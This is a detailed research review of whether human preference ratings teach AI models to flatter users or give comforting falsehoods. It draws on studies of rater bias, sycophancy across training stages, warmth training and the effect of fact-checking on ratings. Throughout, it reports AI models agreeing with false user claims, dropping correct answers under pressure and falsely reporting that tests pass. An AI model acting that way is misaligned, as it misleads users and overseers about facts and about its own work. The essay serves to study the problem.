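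The trust game measures whether people think someone means well. Levine and Schweitzer designed a second game to measure whether people would rely on someone's word, in which a player either relies on what another person has said or verifies it. In this game, prosocial lies reduced trust. The same lie can make its teller seem kinder and less reliable, so its effect on a rating depends on which quality the rater has in mind, and a thumbs up doesn't show which one that was.

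The worry for AI training is that raters who notice a comforting falsehood might excuse it as kind. In the earlier model, k was 2 and the comfort premium c was 0.4. If k fell to 0.4, raters who noticed the falsehood would be indifferent between the two answers. Whenever k is no larger than c, the falsehood would win at least half of all comparisons however many raters noticed it, so giving raters better evidence would never make the truthful answer win most comparisons.

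These experiments make that extreme look unlikely for most AI errors. The lies that raised trust were meant to benefit the other person, and a false "all tests pass" doesn't benefit anyone who needs working software. A novelist who is told that a weak chapter is ready might see the lie as kind, at least until the book is rejected. In a related paper, which they discussed in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Levine and Schweitzer argued that many people consider helpful lies ethical. That judgment depends on the lie being helpful, and people who rate a single answer often can't tell whether it will help. Separating c from k would require an experiment that shows raters pleasant and unpleasant versions of both true and false answers.

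### Whether people believe good news too readily

A preference for good news could also lead people to trust pleasant claims more than the evidence warrants. Their detection rate would then fall as falsehoods became more comforting. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested for this bias with more than 1,500 people in the United States. Participants answered factual questions, such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for at least five years. They gave the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low.

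Participants then read a message telling them either that the true answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that it came from True News. Because they had already judged both directions equally likely, the message gave them no information about its source, and a consistent reasoner would always answer 50%. If people gave higher estimates when the message said that more children survive, the extra trust had to come from wanting it to be true.

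On average, participants gave good news a 57.5% chance of being true and bad news 57.8%. After adjusting for differences between people and questions, Thaler estimated the effect of good news at −0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, which makes a bias of even two points towards good news unlikely. People whose first guesses were too hopeful did not trust good news more than people whose guesses were too gloomy did, so the average does not hide opposite biases in optimists and pessimists. Participants generally trusted messages slightly too much, whether pleasant or not.

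The same method did detect bias on other subjects. Participants considered news 5.3 points more likely to be true when it favoured their political party, and 8.5 points more likely when it said they had performed better in the experiment than they had guessed. The second effect came mostly from people who had overestimated their performance (11.8 points, against 3.1 for those who had underestimated it), although both subgroup estimates are imprecise.

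Suppose that the rater from the earlier example, who believed 70% of claims of success, trusted a flattering claim 8.5 percentage points more. With the same payoffs, the claim's expected value would rise from 5.5 to about 6.8, a modest addition to the credit that the described outcome already earned without any bias. This addition applies only when the news concerns the rater personally, as when a novelist judges praise of their own chapter. Thaler's experiments did not involve AI, and how people rate AI that agrees with them is a separate question.

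Thaler's null result narrows the case for this view but does not refute it. His participants improved their chance of a $10 bonus by stating their beliefs accurately, while someone clicking a thumbs up has no such incentive. More importantly, he measured belief, and a person can enjoy a statement without believing it more firmly. Thaler also surveyed two separate groups. Most respondents in one expected good news to make people happier, while those in the other were about as likely to expect a bias towards believing bad news as towards believing good news. Raters could likewise give extra points to a cheerful answer that they find no more credible than the gloomy one.

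### Reassurance can be worth rewarding

Someone who gives extra credit for comfort is not necessarily making a mistake. *Compassion*, a review of healthcare research, describes a trial in which 210 women, some of them breast cancer survivors, watched either a standard video of a doctor or one in which the doctor showed more compassion. Those who saw the more compassionate doctor were less anxious afterwards, but they did not remember more of the treatment information or make better hypothetical treatment decisions. A score based only on accuracy or understanding would not have measured this benefit.

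People can get this kind of comfort without being told anything false. The National Cancer Institute's *Communication in Cancer Care* lists both lower anxiety and better awareness of prognosis among the benefits of good communication, so the two can go together. To preserve this benefit, a developer could reward an assistant for how it delivers bad news, but not for changing the news.

Tanco and colleagues filmed a harder case, in which the two doctors were equally empathetic and the comfort came from the content. A defender of the patients' preference could reasonably say that hope has value for someone who is dying, and that this patient had few medical decisions left to get wrong. The ratings don't show this view to be false. But Tanco and colleagues also point out that patients who have discussed the end of life with their doctors are more likely to receive care that fits their values.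 Vague hope can keep a patient from having that conversation, and neither the patient nor anyone rating the doctor would necessarily notice.

The value of reassurance therefore depends a good deal on what the listener still has to decide. A hopeful guess may do little harm to a person waiting for a test result that nothing can now change. The same guess could be dangerous to someone deciding whether to have a mole removed, though it would be just as pleasant to hear.

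## The view that preference data favour agreement only weakly

The studies of messengers and doctors make it plausible that raters like good news, but none measured how often people choose it over the truth when they compare AI answers. Developers have published large records of such comparisons, and some researchers who have analysed them conclude that raters mostly reward accuracy. On this view, raters favour comforting answers only slightly, and most reassuring falsehoods come from other stages of training or from how a company sets up the finished assistant.

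### The 2023 regression

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

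P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is a feature's score and each α is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry rule with the difference between two answers' scores split into 23 parts. The researchers used a Bayesian method. They began by assuming that every weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, then updated that assumption using the data.

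The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the comparisons that were not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the features seem to capture most of what was predictable about the raters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a win, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

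A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a lead of about 0.24. If the comfort premium were that size and the penalty for a noticed lie stayed at 2, raters would choose the truth as often as the lie once about one in seven noticed the lie.

Later papers often cite this regression as evidence that raters teach models to flatter. It can't establish whether they do, because it gives agreement the same weight whether the user was right or wrong.

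### When the user is right

Suppose one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees, users are right 80% of the time, and raters pick the accurate answer 75% of the time. The agreeing answer then wins 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of comparisons, even though these raters have no preference for agreement itself. Researchers who counted all agreement as sycophancy would mistake the raters' accuracy for a preference for flattery.

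In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a language-model grader to tell the two apart. It first labels each claim in the user's message, for instance as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the AI's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules combine the labels and the rating to decide whether the agreement is appropriate. Endorsing the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun is fine, while endorsing the claim that vaccines cause autism counts as "inappropriate agreement". Letting a false claim pass unchallenged can also count.

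The researchers checked the grader against three human labellers on 299 replies, and it matched the majority on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a reply that most of the labellers had accepted, so its absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are probably somewhat too high.

### Three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the grader on three public datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a website that shows two answers, usually from different models. Community Alignment contains choices that people in five countries made among four answers, and its designers wanted it to capture diverse values. The researchers kept only conversations in which the user had made at least one claim.

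The gap in the table below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column shows the same difference for inappropriate agreement alone.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
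| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Raters did favour agreeable answers, but most of that preference disappears when warranted agreement is excluded. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a sound claim, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable objection to answers that contradict a user who is right.

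If raters simply liked agreement, the gap should be about as large when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the comparisons by the validity and subject of the user's claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
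| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

HH-RLHF fits the sceptical view fairly well, since raters rewarded agreement with valid claims much more than agreement with invalid moral ones. Community Alignment fits it better still, because its raters leaned against the more agreeable answer by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. Chatbot Arena is harder to reconcile with this view. Its largest gap in the table, +23.4, is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid.

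Language doesn't explain the contrast, because the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only +0.7. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the contrast comes from how each project collected its ratings. A visitor to Chatbot Arena picks whichever answer they like, whereas someone working on a project about values may judge more deliberately. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their questions and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

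*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) points out that *ELEPHANT*'s measure of validation counts any acknowledgement of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. These raters may therefore have been rewarding kindness rather than falsehood.

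### Sycophancy before the ratings

If raters are not the main source of sycophancy, something else must be. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and inferred that earlier training stages had probably contributed.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually teach a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, the models' scores on three tests of sycophancy were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it level or lower in the other five.

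The models were small, with three to eight billion parameters. A more serious problem is that leading commercial models wrote a sizeable share of the example answers, and those models had already gone through preference training, so human tastes could have entered through the examples. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence because the companies don't publish their training recipes.

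Part of the behaviour seems to come from ordinary text. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, including some trained only to predict text. When a question included someone's wrong suggestion, even these models shifted towards it, and they shifted more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They rarely abandoned a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, but every version with further training did so more often.

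Further training need not involve human raters, though. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, one of the open models in the Yang and Zehr study. Preference training made the model give up correct answers under pressure more often, 32% of the time instead of 12%. For about half of the training pairs, nobody had judged the answers. The developers had a large model write one answer and a much smaller model write the other, and marked the large model's answer as better.

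The large model happened to give in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues trained a new model only on pairs of answers from these two, with the large model's answers labelled as better, and it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Yet the pairs contained almost no visible flattery. When only one of two answers endorsed a user's premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. The model apparently picked up the large model's tendency from faint differences spread across the dataset. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which used the same setup, could not find the source in the data either.

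This is good evidence that a preference dataset can produce sycophancy even when no rater has shown a preference for it. It also weakens the argument from the Meta figures, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues inspected labels but did not train a model on them, and the OLMo pairs would have passed a similar inspection.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the test. For the same stage of OLMo 3, Yang, Zehr and colleagues recorded only a small rise, from 60.5% to 63.8%, on a test in which the user pushes back with increasingly elaborate arguments. The two studies' results match more closely for Tülu 3, another open model, which gave in slightly less after its original preference training.

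### Judges, profiles and warmth

Companies can also introduce agreement through their own design choices. When an AI model does the rating, for instance, the developer has to tell it what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write scoring instructions, or rubrics, for 20 attractive values. Their request never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for "social harmony" favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The one for "supportiveness" penalised answers that challenged the user's position.

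The researchers then trained a small Llama model against each rubric, and separately against a rubric that rewarded the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference was 2.95 points, up from 0.34 at step 10, and all 20 attractive values produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, at 6 points.

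The researchers deliberately chose these values from about 3,600 because they tended to make an AI judge prefer sycophantic answers. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree, but not how often companies' rubrics do so.

A reward model can also favour flattery more than the people it is supposed to imitate do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on five features, including vagueness, jargon and sycophancy. The models strongly favoured these features and matched human preferences poorly, which the paper traces partly to skewed training data. Some of an assistant's flattery may therefore come from a reward model that misrepresents raters' choices.

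Other causes operate after training. Many assistants receive a short profile of the user along with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of an invented person and containing a dubious claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model showed an increase, the smallest being 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and the largest 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

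A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone did not cause the increase. Real users give fewer and vaguer clues about themselves than these invented users, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday use. Still, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models often agreed more when given context from real users.

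Raters may still be partly responsible, even though none of them chose those profiles. The model can infer from a profile what the user would like to hear, and earlier ratings could have trained it to answer accordingly.

Training for warmth comes closest of the rival causes to explaining comforting falsehoods in particular. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using ratings or a reward model. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average.

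The increase grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 for plain questions, so the models that sounded kindest gave less reliable answers to people in distress.

The warm models' extra errors seem to have come from warmth itself rather than from fine-tuning in general. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models made between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer. The warm models also kept almost all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that did worse on the knowledge test.

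Lambert's example of the panicking presenter showed that a warm answer can be entirely true. This experiment suggests that models don't easily separate warmth from comforting falsehoods, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to soften hard truths. Ratings could still indirectly cause these falsehoods if companies train for warmth because users reward it.

### What a measure of agreement can miss

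The gaps in the Meta study look small partly because in 80% to 87% of comparisons, the grader flagged both answers for inappropriate agreement or neither. Where it flagged only one, that answer won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 58% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.3, not far below the premium of 0.4 in the earlier model. The flagged answers may have won for other reasons, such as better writing, so these figures are not estimates of the comfort premium. Still, the link between agreement and winning in the first two datasets is stronger than the headline gaps suggest.

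The grader could also have made random errors, which would make a real preference look smaller than it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models as graders. Any two of the three agreed on which answer was more validating, or that the two were equal, only 54% to 61% of the time. All three still found a positive gap in every dataset, so the direction of the preference looks right.

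Averages can hide strong preferences within particular groups of comparisons. The +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is hard to dismiss as chance. The study reported only groups of more than 100 comparisons, and even a group of 100 would have a standard error of about 7 points, although the study examined many groups. The gap in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 when a lot was, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

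Even within Community Alignment, the gap varies. Among American raters, it was +10.1 for invalid factual claims, though that figure rests on 375 comparisons from about 125 choices. For contested claims that users made about themselves, it was −14.2. A model trained on one of these datasets picks up its particular mixture of preferences, and optimisation can enlarge even a small bias.

A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from sound ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters will mostly reward agreement for good reasons. The reward model may then learn simply to score agreement highly, even when the user is wrong.

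A bigger limitation is that the Meta study measured agreement, not comfort. A request to repair a program contains no claim to agree with, so the study would have excluded a choice between a true and a false test report. The 2023 regression came a little closer to measuring comfort, because it scored answers separately for how optimistic, empathetic and motivating they were. But an optimistic answer may be accurate, and the regression did not test whether raters rewarded optimism more or less when it was false.

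The grader also has trouble with the falsehoods that matter most here, because it relies on the text of a conversation and what a language model learned in training. It can detect a popular myth about vaccines but not a false report about a test run whose output it was not given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their method does not extend to advice or matters of taste where no reference answer exists.

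The falsehoods a grader can recognise are probably also the ones raters notice most often. An audit made up mostly of these could therefore show that raters prefer the truth, even if the same raters reward falsehoods that neither they nor the grader can detect.

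## Whether raters choose the truth when they can check it

Letting raters check claims should help separate the possible causes of the comfort premium. If raters reward "all tests pass" only because they cannot check it, the premium should disappear once they can run the tests. If they also like good news for its own sake, some of the premium should remain even when they know the news is false.

The difference may be hard to detect. The earlier model used a comfort premium of 0.4 and a penalty of 2 for a lie that raters notice. If every rater notices the lie, it wins 12% of comparisons when checking removes the premium and 17% when the premium remains. An experiment would need about 800 comparisons in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If only half the raters notice, the gap shrinks to about 2.4 percentage points, and each group would need about 6,000 comparisons.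 A study could therefore show that checking helps a great deal without settling whether raters like comfort for its own sake.

### Judging misconceptions without looking them up

In a 2023 experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested raters on questions with known answers. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular false beliefs, and a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers verified them. For each misconception, raters read a message from a user who believed it, then two replies, one that agreed with the user and one that explained why the user was wrong.

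The false replies were unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 replies for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the true replies. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair, making 1,330 comparisons in total. The crowdworkers had to choose the better reply without checking outside sources. They were independent raters, who had not written the user's message and were not affected by the answer.

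The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, how likely each was to be true. The easiest level includes the claims that climate change is a hoax and that money is the only form of wealth. The hardest includes the claims that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and that a probability density can never exceed one. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so its estimates across roughly the first six levels differ by only fractions of a percentage point, and a person might well have ranked those misconceptions differently.

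Raters generally preferred the true replies, but less reliably as difficulty rose. The paper plots the results for each level without printing the percentages. At the hardest level, the average rater chose the falsehood in more than 35% of comparisons. That level contains only about 33 misconceptions, so a few especially convincing replies could have shifted the figure.

Falsehoods did better where raters were less likely to know the truth, which supports the view that raters choose falsehoods because they can't check the facts. But the trend doesn't rule out a preference for comforting replies. In the earlier model, a falsehood wins 35% of comparisons if there is no comfort premium and 39% of raters notice the error, but also if the premium is 0.4 and 58% notice. The researchers recorded which reply raters chose but not whether they noticed the error, so the results can't distinguish these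 two cases.

The misconceptions also included both pleasant claims, such as that people can eat unlimited diet food and still lose weight, and unpleasant ones, such as that WiFi causes cancer. Sharma and colleagues reported the comparisons only by difficulty. Sorting them by how welcome each claim was would have partly tested the comfort premium.

They also ran the reward model used to train Claude 2 on the same misconceptions. It scored the false reply above a bare contradiction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. When the true reply included an explanation, the model preferred the false one much less often, though still 45% of the time at the hardest level. An honest answer that gives no reasons seems to be at a serious disadvantage against a detailed false one.

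### Three minutes and a search engine

Raters who are allowed to look things up may still not have time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired crowdworkers to look for errors in AI answers and asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. In that time, the worker had to read a prompt and two answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error, which leaves about 12 seconds per judgement, including the reading.

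A separate group only gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. They earned £0.30 per pair, which at the same hourly rate pays for less than a minute and a half of work. Nobody asked them to check facts, and they could use whatever criteria they thought important.

Hosking and colleagues also varied how confident the answers sounded, using a hidden instruction to the model to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Because the instruction might also change how many errors the model made, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

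| Style of answer | Errors found by researchers | Errors found by crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| Default | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, the reverse of the true order. A developer who used their error counts to reward accuracy would have trained the model to sound confident.

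If we use the last column as a rough estimate of the detection rate and keep the premium at 0.4 and the penalty at 2, a comforting falsehood would win 35% of comparisons in a cautious style, 51% in the default style and 56% in an authoritative one. The same falsehood could therefore win or lose most comparisons depending on how confidently the model stated it.

These percentages are imprecise. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, and they knew what they were testing. The crowdworker figures use the most common verdict among several people, which can hide a lone rater who noticed the mistake. The models also date from 2023, and current assistants are much more capable. Still, the gap between the two groups is large, even though the crowdworkers had instructions to check.

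Carelessness probably doesn't explain the missed errors. To check workers' attention, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. But they also rated it as less factual, although its facts were no worse and the instructions said to judge facts independently of the request. Their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced their accuracy ratings. Raters might overrate the accuracy of a cheerful report of success for the same reason, though the researchers didn't test this.

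When Hosking and colleagues compared the two groups' judgements, they also found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Honest reports of failure may therefore score poorly, because "I could not fix them" can look like a refusal. Factual errors may have had little weight partly because the raters who gave overall scores missed them. Workers who had just looked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so the task that comes before a rating can change it.

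Raters could save time by asking another chatbot to check the answer, but, like the grader in the Meta study, the chatbot could not detect a false test report without seeing the test output. Models trained on similar text may also repeat the same misconceptions, and their agreement would then make the rater more confident without making the answer more likely to be true.

### Confidence and citations as substitutes for checking

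A rater who can't check a claim has to rely on other signs of whether it is true. Confident wording would be a reasonable sign if models sounded sure only when they had good grounds. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how assertive explanations sounded with how certain the model was internally, and found almost no correlation (0.064). The automated measure of assertiveness correlated fairly well with people's own impressions (0.55). So people can recognize how confident an answer sounds, but they can infer very little from that about how certain the model is.

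Citations should be a better sign of truth, because readers can follow them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing assistants that could search the web. Users from 136 countries asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models, and could vote for the one they preferred.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model open the cited pages and judge whether each one supported its claim. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley–Terry rule. Users gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones, with weights of 0.273 and 0.285 respectively. On the study's normalised scale, a lead of one unit in either kind corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons.

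Contradicting citations had no significant effect, although users could have caught the contradiction by reading the cited page. This suggests many users never opened the pages or did not read them closely. In *OmniScientist* (2025), a project on AI systems for research, the number of citations almost decided votes on literature reviews, especially when one answer had many more than the other.

The Search Arena result is only a correlation. Models that cite more sources may also write better answers. The citations that the researchers' model labelled irrelevant were sometimes close to the topic, so users may have needed to read carefully to see that the page did not quite support the claim. The votes were also noisy. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

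Researchers seem harder to impress when they rate answers in their own field. *SciArena* (2025) collected scientists' votes on answers about the scientific literature. Supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning, with a weight of 0.155, but irrelevant ones lowered it. Longer answers had a smaller advantage than in Search Arena, with a weight of 0.14 compared with 0.33.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for differences in length, content and the models that wrote the answers. A one-standard-deviation lead in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same lead in source diversity raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by people with doctoral training, raters penalised answers whose citations did not match their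 reference lists. Raters in both datasets had access to the cited sources.

Four AI judges made the same comparisons without being able to open the sources, and they favoured diverse citations more strongly than the scientists did. The same lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, depending on the judge, compared with 1.8 points for the scientists. This matters because developers also use AI judges to produce preference data. A judge that sees only the text can count different names and dates but cannot check whether the sources say what the answer claims.

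Access to the sources doesn't by itself explain why the scientists were more discerning, because the sources in Search Arena were also public web pages. The scientists knew more about the subject, and they may have cared more about getting it right. We can't tell which difference between the groups was responsible, as with the contrast that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The comparison does show that giving people a link to the evidence isn't enough to make them use it.

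### When ordinary people can judge the news

Research on misinformation is more encouraging about what ordinary people can do. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) examined 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated accuracy from the headline and opening sentence alone. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers from each side of politics agreed closely with the professionals' ratings. MIT News put the cost at about $0.90 per story.

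Such groups do well because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If each of five raters independently has a 35% chance of choosing the falsehood, about the rate at the hardest level of the misconception experiment, a majority will choose it only 24% of the time. But if each has a 56% chance, as when one rater in ten notices the lie in the earlier model, a majority will choose it 61% of the time. Adding more raters makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer each rater is more likely to choose, even when that answer is the falsehood.

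Political balance helped Allen's groups because liberals and conservatives often err in opposite directions. But there is no obvious group whose preference for bad news would offset a preference for good news. If most people would rather hear that a mole is harmless, a politically balanced panel will still favor that answer.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, tested whether research would improve such ratings. Three groups of liberal and conservative crowdworkers judged 374 articles. The first group only read the article. The second also had to search for evidence and provide a link to the best they found. The third reviewed links that the second group had collected, instead of searching.

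Both kinds of research reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. With research, a panel of 16 or more crowdworkers matched a journalist's ratings better than a panel of three other journalists did. In a University of Michigan article about the study, Resnick said crowdworkers could stand in for journalists "only if you ask the crowdworkers to do some searching." That condition may be too strict, since Allen's groups did well without any searching, but the studies used different articles and measures of success.

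Other experiments found that searching online can make people worse at recognising a false story. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge popular news articles, many only a day or two old. Six professional fact-checkers judged the articles at the same time, and an article counted as false or misleading if that was their most common verdict. In the first study, the researchers randomly encouraged some participants to search before answering. In the next three, participants judged an article, searched and then judged it again.

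| Study | Judgements of false articles | Rise in the share calling them true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3. Same articles as study 2, three to six months later | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19, within 72 hours | 772 | 6.7 points |

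In relative terms, searching made people about a fifth more likely to believe a false article. In the second study, 17.6% of those who had correctly called the article false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false". Being asked twice could have changed some answers there, but it can't explain the first study's result, because each person in that study judged an article once.

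A fifth study suggests why this happened. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. People whose searches returned lower-quality sources were more likely to believe the false articles, while seeing high-quality sources had no clear association with belief. Aslett and colleagues suggest that participants were searching in "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little credible information. Low-quality sites often copy one another's stories, so a reader who looks for a second source may find the same falsehood repeated and take it as confirmation. But the researchers did not choose which results people saw, and gullible people may have typed searches that returned worse sources.

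The effect isn't universal. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet, with average ratings of the content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers were already doubtful, and they could probably find plenty of reliable material about the pandemic. But the COVID-19 study in the table had the opposite result, so plentiful coverage doesn't guarantee that searching will help.

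*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* helps reconcile these results. People judged news more accurately when they could read the full article and see its source, but encouraging them to search made them more likely to believe both true and false stories. Searching could therefore improve ratings overall if most of the articles are true, while also leading raters to believe more of the false ones. Crowdworkers in Resnick's study also had to pick out their best evidence, which may have made them search more carefully. The panel result was based on at least 16 combined judgements.

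For AI ratings, the benefit of searching probably depends on the claim. A rater who looks up a common belief about vaccines will find good sources, but one who looks up a new product or a rumour from that morning may find only pages that repeat it. Searching can't show whether the tests passed on someone else's computer or whether a particular novel is ready for publishers. To check those claims, the rater needs the test log or an experienced editor. Comforting falsehoods about the user or the AI's own work will often be impossible to check by searching, so the studies of news are weak evidence about them.

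### Comfort and checking in the same experiment

None of these experiments varied both how pleasant a false claim was and whether people could check it. Sharma's raters judged pleasant and unpleasant misconceptions together, without access to sources. Aslett's participants could search, and the researchers recorded whether each article suited the reader's politics but used this only as a statistical control. Thaler varied how welcome the news was, but his participants could not investigate it. In the lottery experiments, people knew the result for certain, but nobody had lied to them about it.

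The results suggest that raters often choose falsehoods because they lack knowledge or good evidence. Raters chose the truth more often when the misconception was easier, and scientists with access to the sources marked down irrelevant citations. We would expect neither finding if people cared only about hearing something agreeable. But both are compatible with raters still giving a modest bonus for comfort after checking, because a bonus of 0.4 would be easy to miss next to a penalty of 2.

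Comfort could also affect ratings by changing which claims raters check. A rater with three minutes for two answers can look up perhaps one claim. If they look up the unwelcome one and let the pleasant one stand, they will catch fewer comforting falsehoods, even if they reject every one they catch. An experiment that required raters to check every claim would then show little preference for comfort, while ordinary ratings would still reward it. Thaler's finding that people trust good and bad news equally makes this less likely, but that finding is about what people believe, and they may choose what to check differently.

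## Whether it matters that the rater is the person being reassured

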